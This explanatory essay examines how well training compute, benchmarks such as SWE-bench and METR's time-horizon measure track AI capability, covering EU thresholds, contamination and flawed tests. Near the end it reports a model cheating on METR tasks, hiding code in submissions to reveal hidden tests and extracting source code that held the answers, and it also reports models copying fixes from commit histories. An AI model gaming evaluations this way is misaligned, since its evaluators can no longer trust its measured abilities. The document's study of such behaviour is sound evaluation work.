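The EU's threshold is still 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July 2026, when amendments to the Act took effect, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

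The threshold dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training compute doubles about every six months, a rate at which the largest training runs grow 32-fold in two and a half years. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition changes as models improve, but the threshold does not. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission had not committed to doing so when Bertuzzi wrote.

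### Newer models beat older ones at equal compute

Using a fixed threshold also means assuming that a given amount of compute produces about the same capability in a new model as in an old one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on 56 base models (models not yet turned into chatbots) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because technical reports began around then to describe training data chosen or rewritten to suit benchmark tasks.

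They compared the two groups on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, using the formula

score = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and a is the gain from further compute. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

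Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before running MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 maths problems before running GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared. The older models improved far more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

A second test of this explanation used only older models, comparing the originals with copies that differed only in having had one round of practice. The practised copies beat the originals by about as much as newer models had beaten older ones. When every model got further practice, the gap closed again.

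| Gap in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer over older models, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Practised over unpractised copies of older models | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same copies, after further practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from being better at its multiple-choice format. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, usually measure how probable a model finds each answer, without listing the options. Newer and older models did not differ significantly when scored that way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Removing the options from MMLU cut the newer models' lead there to under 1 point. If that lead had come from memorising the test questions or learning more facts,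 more of it should have remained.

A relation between compute and score fitted on models from before November 2023 would therefore have underestimated later models' scores by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The relation had shifted upwards but remained strong, since the formula with the extra term for newer models explained over 90% of the variation in scores. König and colleagues point out that people can easily credit the improvement to better architectures, because architecture and training data changed over the same years.

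The two gaps may mean different things, because a gain from familiarity with lettered options is weak evidence of what a model knows, while a model that has practised maths problems may really be better at maths. In both cases, the extra training adds very little to total compute. One pass through the maths problems covers about 200 million tokens, which is 0.01% of the 2 trillion that Meta used for Llama 2, yet it raised the GSM8K scores of the copies in the second test by 22 points.

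None of this tests the relation at the frontier, because the models in the study used less compute than the EU's threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

### Reasoning, inference and distillation

Since late 2024, developers have also relied more on reasoning training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers after working through a problem at length. It can improve a model greatly without training a larger one from scratch. OpenAI does not publish its compute figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was the stronger model, so if the estimate is right, ranking the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order.

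Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of working uses 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations on one question. It would take about 7 billion such answers to use 10²⁵ operations. A training threshold doesn't count this extra compute, which is tiny compared with training but can make a large difference to an answer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compares GPT-5.4 with itself at different reasoning settings, so training compute cannot explain the difference in results. The model's science score, relative to the score predicted from its coding result, was 7.8 points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the standard setting.

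In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer, which would put the second model well below both thresholds. The hundredfold difference is illustrative rather than measured, so it provides little evidence of how much inference can replace training in practice.

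Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations, or 1% of the EU's threshold, even if the teacher's training took a hundred times the threshold. According to a recital of the AI Act, a model's total should include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, which would include producing the teacher's answers. Neither item covers training the teacher, which is the main source of what the small model learns.

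### When small models predict large ones

Developers use a more direct proxy for their own decisions. They test a design on small models, then extrapolate the results to the size they intend to build. This saves a lot of compute, because training compute grows with the square of model size when data grows in proportion. One training run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

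Small-scale experiments have predicted capability well when everything except scale stayed the same. König and colleagues describe how DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Small models can also help choose training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a test of 25 collections of training text on models of 14 sizes. With suitable measures, small models predicted how the collections would rank for a billion-parameter model, using 0.01% of its compute, though a billion parameters is small by current standards.

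The predictions have often failed when the training recipe changed. According to König and colleagues, several studies found that scaling laws for model and dataset size held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Another found that small models were no longer a valid guide to choosing training data once other training settings changed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for the first result. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their architectures differ. Changing the data breaks this link, so a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more capable.

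Poor tuning can also hide a real scaling law. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used the results to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters. With 4 combinations of hyperparameters per model size they saw no scaling law, with 64 a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models are harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the combinations for the smallest models came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million parameters.

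In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded from scaling experiments that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. Developers followed this advice and made the expensive mistake of training several large models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Subsequent work traced the disagreement to methodological choices that mainly affect small models, including how researchers tuned those models.

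Even a good fit can extrapolate badly. Take two invented laws, in which x is compute as a multiple of the smallest experiment:

| Compute (x) | 2.0 + 2.0 × x^(−0.20) | 1.5 + 2.5 × x^(−0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 2.32 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 1.81 |

A little noise in the small experiments would make the two indistinguishable, but they give different predictions for the large model because they use different values for E, the loss that no amount of compute removes. Lourie and colleagues found this in practice when they compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network at a manageable size. The less popular design appeared to overtake the other at sizes beyond those they tested if each design had its own E, but never did if both shared the same E. Lourie and colleagues prefer the popular design, partly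 because it is easier to tune, but they cannot tell from their small models which assumption about E is right.

More small runs would make the estimates more precise, but they wouldn't test whether the same scaling law holds at larger sizes. A middle-sized run can reveal a bad extrapolation early, but only a run at the target size can establish whether the prediction is correct at that size.

Some abilities don't appear in small models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached about 10²² training operations, so the scores of smaller models couldn't be used to predict those of larger ones. Training the models on 64,000 practice examples lowered that point to about 6 × 10²⁰. It also raised the share of variation in scores explained by the logarithm of compute from 63% to 95%. Giving every model the same practice may therefore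 let a developer predict a larger model's score from smaller ones, but the prediction is for a larger model that has also had the practice.

### Predicting one benchmark from another

If compute is a poor guide to a finished model, a score on one benchmark might predict its score on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* tries this on 34 models from ten laboratories, using SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software, to predict scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond:

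GPQA = 0.513 × SWE-bench + 46.4

The study tests whether the relation holds for an unfamiliar developer by removing one laboratory's models, fitting the line to the rest and predicting the missing scores. Across the four laboratories with at least three models, the average error was 9.2 points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. BenchPress had a median error of under 5 points when predicting later models, but it used five of each model's scores instead of one.

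A correlation of 0.72 makes prediction errors only about 30% smaller than giving every model the average science score. The 95% prediction interval extends 16.2 points either side of the predicted score. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench, the interval runs from 71% to 104%, beyond the maximum possible score of 100%. All five models released after the study's cut-off fell within the interval, but this is a weak test because the interval is so wide.

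The relation is least useful among the best coding models, whose SWE-bench scores are almost equal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 1.2 points apart on SWE-bench, so the formula predicts nearly the same science score for both, but the study lists their science scores as 74.1% and 91.3%, respectively.

Most of the scores come from the developers, and at least one looks wrong. The study lists DeepSeek-V3's GPQA score as 75.9%, but DeepSeek's technical report gives 59.1%, and 75.9% is the model's score on MMLU-Pro. With a GPQA score of 59.1%, the model would fall about 9 points below the line instead of 8 above it. The broad conclusion that models that code well also tend to do well at science questions probably holds despite such errors. Claims about particular laboratories are less reliable because each rests on a handful of models.

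### Are compute thresholds still useful as a first filter?

Most defenders of compute thresholds see compute as an easy way to decide which models deserve closer examination, not as a measure of capability. Ansari, who criticizes relying on training compute alone, accepts this use but wants other controls to cover what happens after training. The AI Act also treats compute as a starting point, since exceeding 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that the provider can contest. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), note that the threshold is one of several ways to identify models with systemic risk, though the most concrete.

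A training compute threshold used as a first filter can tolerate many false alarms, because closer examination can clear a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model is worse, since it may never be examined. The evidence on newer training methods bears mainly on these misses, because practice on test-like tasks, reasoning training and distillation all let models below a threshold do what once required more compute.

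Suppose these methods let a developer match the capability of an older model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using a tenth of the compute. A threshold meant to catch that capability would have to drop to 10²⁴ FLOP. Because rising training budgets also push more models above any fixed threshold, it would then catch far more models than its designers intended. Raising the threshold would reduce the burden but miss more of the efficient models. This makes it harder to claim that a threshold can affect only a few companies and still miss very little.

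A regulator has reason to raise a compute threshold as training budgets grow if the aim is to supervise whichever models are currently most advanced, but to lower it as training becomes more efficient if the concern is a fixed level of dangerous ability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the EU's threshold, with regulators and expert groups assessing it between reviews. A review would need to test the capabilities of models just below the threshold as well as above it, because testing only those above it cannot show how many the threshold misses.

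*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on developers' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Even with accurate figures, the filter would work best on models that differ greatly in compute. The strong relation in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' data spans several orders of magnitude, while disputes over a threshold usually concern models whose compute differs by only a factor of a few.

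Training compute is still a reasonable trigger for testing, since it is known early and the largest training runs are an obvious place to look for new capabilities. Compute below the threshold is much weaker evidence that a model needs no testing. The AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone first has to find out what the model can do.

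## Automated tests as a measure of coding ability

Coding ability seems easy to measure, because a computer can run a model's code and check the result. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023.

### How SWE-bench scores a model

Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A user reported a problem, and a developer later fixed it in a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark's software then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail before the developer's fix and pass after it, so they check whether the problem is gone. Tests in the second set pass both before and after, so they check that the patch has not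 broken anything else. The model solves the task only if its patch passes every test.

Passing the tests is a proxy for fixing the problem. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that developers wrote most of the tests in the first set to confirm one particular fix rather than to accept every fix that works. In one task, a user had noticed that an option called "copy" had no effect. The test required the software to show a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

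To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious flaw. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones.

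### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

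They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required a particular way of writing the fix. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for things the description did not ask for. One pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
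- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, partly because maintainers had merged the original fixes. But a merged fix shows only that one solution passes the tests, and other correct solutions may fail. OpenAI's figure is a minimum, since the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks.

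### Why the flaws matter more near the top

GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 82 flawed tasks were among them, three quarters of its failures would have been on tasks with no known flaw. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 96 tasks, and up to 82 of those failures could be on flawed tasks.

Flawed tasks can also change the ranking of the best models. The table shows four invented models on a benchmark with 418 sound tasks and 82 flawed ones.

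| Model | Sound tasks solved | Flawed tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 33.4% |
| B | 50% | 0% | 41.8% |
| C | 99% | 0% | 82.8% |
| D | 96% | 20% | 83.5% |

A and B both lose some points, but B still scores clearly higher. C does better than D on the sound tasks, but D scores higher overall because it passes a fifth of the flawed ones. C's lead on the sound tasks can only be small, so the flawed tasks determine which of the two ranks higher.

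### Does a score above 84% show that a model has seen the answers?

A model that solved all 418 sound tasks and none of the others would score 83.6%. A higher score could still come from skill, rather than from something like having seen the solutions in training, because the flawed tests may accept some correct solutions. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which leaves open that some can be solved. A narrow test accepts any fix that happens to make the same choice as the original developer. A model that knows a project's conventions, like a good human programmer, will often make that choice.

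Some of these passes seem to come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had appeared in the project around version 4.1. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores. A model that solved all the sound tasks and 31 flawed ones would score 89.8%.

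Aggarwal and Hu measured how often models pass tests that are too strict. They had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task only if both models judged the tests too strict. Among tasks that people had already classified, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. Across SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 23% of tasks. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. Some flagged tasks probably have sound tests, but a great many would have to for that alone to explain the 31%. Overly strict tests are therefore much harder to pass than they should be, but not impossible. A score above 84% is a reason to examine individual patches, but it doesn't prove contamination.

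### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. When Pro launched, the best models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23% on Pro, according to Scale Labs. Eight months later, the best score on Pro had risen to 80.3%.

Part of the rise may come from changes in the test settings. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at launch, but Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists it at 36.3% in later runs with a high reasoning setting, no cost limit and up to 250 turns. If the tasks were the same, about 13 of the 57 points came without a change of model.

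In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In the review reported in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share as about 30%. Other estimates vary with how a broken task is defined. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flags 35% of the tasks for overly strict tests alone. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

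These figures can also be used to test the supposed ceiling. Without the 200 broken tasks, 531 are left, so a model that solved all of those and no others would score 72.6%. The best model solved about 587, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. About 30 of the 200 were broken because their tests were too lenient. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 or so tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were vague or misleading. Skill is one possible explanation, and copying is another. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

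### Tests that accept wrong patches

Lenient tests inflate scores. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. One task asked for a change in how a program passes on a database password, which has to be converted to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

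The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. Earlier studies had found fewer wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found 7.8% among the passing patches of three systems. The difference may partly reflect how thorough each study's checks were, though some of the new tests may be too strict.

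The two kinds of error partly cancel out. Yu and colleagues' tests lowered the leading systems' scores by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu estimate that looser tests would raise them by 7 to 12 points. The original scores could therefore be roughly right on average, but the ranking would still be unreliable because the stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 systems.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

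A patch can fix the problem and still be unfit for use because it is badly written or undocumented. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review.

The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged none fit to merge. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for an average task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one did not do what the task required.

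The second comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified itself. Four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks, without being told who had written each one. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rates averaged 24 points below the test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Unlike human developers, the models had only one attempt and could not respond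 to a reviewer. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

METR's calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, and they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined whether the tests could reject a correct fix, not whether they had rejected one good enough to merge. METR's sample was also not random, and with only 27 tasks, the true share with a valid failing patch could be nearly one in five.

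### Did the gap change with newer models?

METR found that the gap between test scores and merge rates grew by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error of 5.5 makes this weak evidence. Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model on the benchmark when it came out, the estimate falls to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap seemed to shrink. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions whether the merge rates in METR's data improved at all.

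The share of passing patches that maintainers accept is a better measure of whether the tests still work as a proxy than the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate. The gap can widen just because more patches pass. On METR's 95 tasks, the number of passing patches rose from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If maintainers accepted exactly half of each model's passing patches, the gap would grow from 16 to 33 percentage points.

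The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5, released between the two, was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models. A test score would therefore overstate GPT-5's usefulness more than theirs, even though GPT-5 isn't the oldest or the weakest of the five models.

The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, and later results come from different benchmarks. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each achieved a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7% on its Senior SWE-Bench, which applies a stricter quality standard. Each model solved 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved by all three. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark based on maintainers' criteria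 for merging. Strong models still often fail such standards, but without test-only scores for the same tasks, it is unclear whether the gap between passing tests and meeting them has changed.

### Repairing the tests

OpenAI proposes addressing the flaws by having experienced developers write new benchmarks privately. This would also reduce contamination, which better tests cannot undo. But SWE-bench Pro was itself a replacement, and it had the same flaws because its tests also came from the projects' own code changes.

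Repairing the existing tests lets researchers rescore old patches without rerunning any model, so older and newer models stay comparable. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overly strict tests, then rescored 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 leading submissions.

Loosening a test can also let wrong patches pass. To check for this, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Some of the 61% may therefore be wrong, but the gap between 61% and 29% suggests that many were correct.

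Repairing a benchmark's tests should make them accept correct patches they had rejected and reject wrong patches they had accepted. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes one task in which the tests required a particular way of storing text, and three patches passed once the repair removed that requirement. In another, the original tests covered only some of the error types named in the task, and the repaired tests caught a wrong patch that had passed. For SWE-bench Pro, researchers have already revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because of narrow tests, and published the result as SWE-Bench Pro Verified. Repaired tests would still not measure code quality, so judging whether a patch is fit to merge would still require a maintainer or a validated substitute.

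## Task length as a measure of autonomy in METR's time horizon

METR measures how large a task an AI model can do on its own by how long the task takes a skilled person. A percentage score on a coding benchmark doesn't measure task size. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters use it as a proxy for how much work AI systems can do without help.

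### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a certain kind of file from four names, take seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a financial program with custom code for graphics chips, takes eight hours. A computer scores every attempt.

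1. Skilled people do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where nobody has a usable time, researchers estimate the length.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A logistic curve is fitted to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
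4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. The curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

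METR's method resembles the item response model behind tinyBenchmarks, except that it bases a task's difficulty on how long the task takes humans, not on past models' answers. A new model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on how older models performed.

The time a model spends working is usually several times shorter than its horizon. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of about that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

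### How well human time predicted difficulty

Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models released between 2019 and 2025, from GPT-2 to o3. The logarithm of the time humans took to complete a task explained about 83% of the variation across tasks in the models' average success rate. The tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. Tasks of the same length still varied widely in difficulty for models.

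To test the measure on real work, Kwa and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempt a handful of tasks from METR's software project. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, and the models' success rates fit the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. One task took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the models did not complete it in about 30 attempts. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a newcomer two hours, which someone who knows the project might finish in a few minutes.

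Kwa and colleagues also rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a resource is limited or the environment changes while the model works. For tasks of the same length, each additional factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Between 2023 and 2025, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. But no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The measure has therefore been validated on a limited range of tasks as well as a limited range of models.

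### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. *How to game the METR plot* had already criticized the earlier suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the time horizons of the leading 2025 models were. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

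In May METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The table shows how the intervals have widened. The first four rows are from January, before METR made the correction described below.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
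|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |

For a model near the top of the suite, the horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at eight-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its horizon is 32 hours if the slope β is 1, and 16 hours if β is 2. Without longer tasks, the slope has to be estimated from shorter ones.

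METR (2026) showed this when it analysed its own modelling choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. The altered results were strictly better, but they made the fitted success curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

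A mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. METR's software had penalised steep curves, which made the fitted curves shallower. This hardly moves the 50% point of a model in the middle of the suite, but it moves a very strong model's 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Errors in the task lengths also matter more for the most capable models. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed lengths, so a model that solves them looks stronger than it is. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. The same correction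 made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

### When the scoring of cheating decides the result

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. Its standard rule marks such attempts as failures. The choice of rule made little difference in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues noted that models sometimes used forbidden methods in one task but that this did not meaningfully affect the results.

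METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some attempts, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

An invented example shows why this can make the horizon impossible to determine. An older model makes 100 attempts at two-hour tasks, with 49 honest successes, 49 honest failures and 2 cases of cheating. A newer model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, with 8 honest successes, 4 honest failures and 8 cases of cheating. The table gives both models' horizons, assuming β = 1, alongside METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

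| Treatment of cheating | Older model (invented) | Newer model (invented) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 1.9 hours | 10.7 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempt | 2.0 hours | 32 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | 2.1 hours | 64 hours | over 270 hours |

Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, which adds to the uncertainty.

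Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible judgement, but METR was using the trend to interpret a result that should have helped to test the trend.

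### Token budgets fixed for older models

An evaluator also has to decide how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. For most of the models whose costs Kwa and colleagues analysed, success levelled off far below the limit, so a higher limit would have changed little. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that this no longer holds for hacking tasks. Many older models soon stopped making progress, while models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

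AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token budget affects time horizons at an 80% success rate. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If horizons doubled every four months with the smaller budget, they would double every two and a half months with the larger one.

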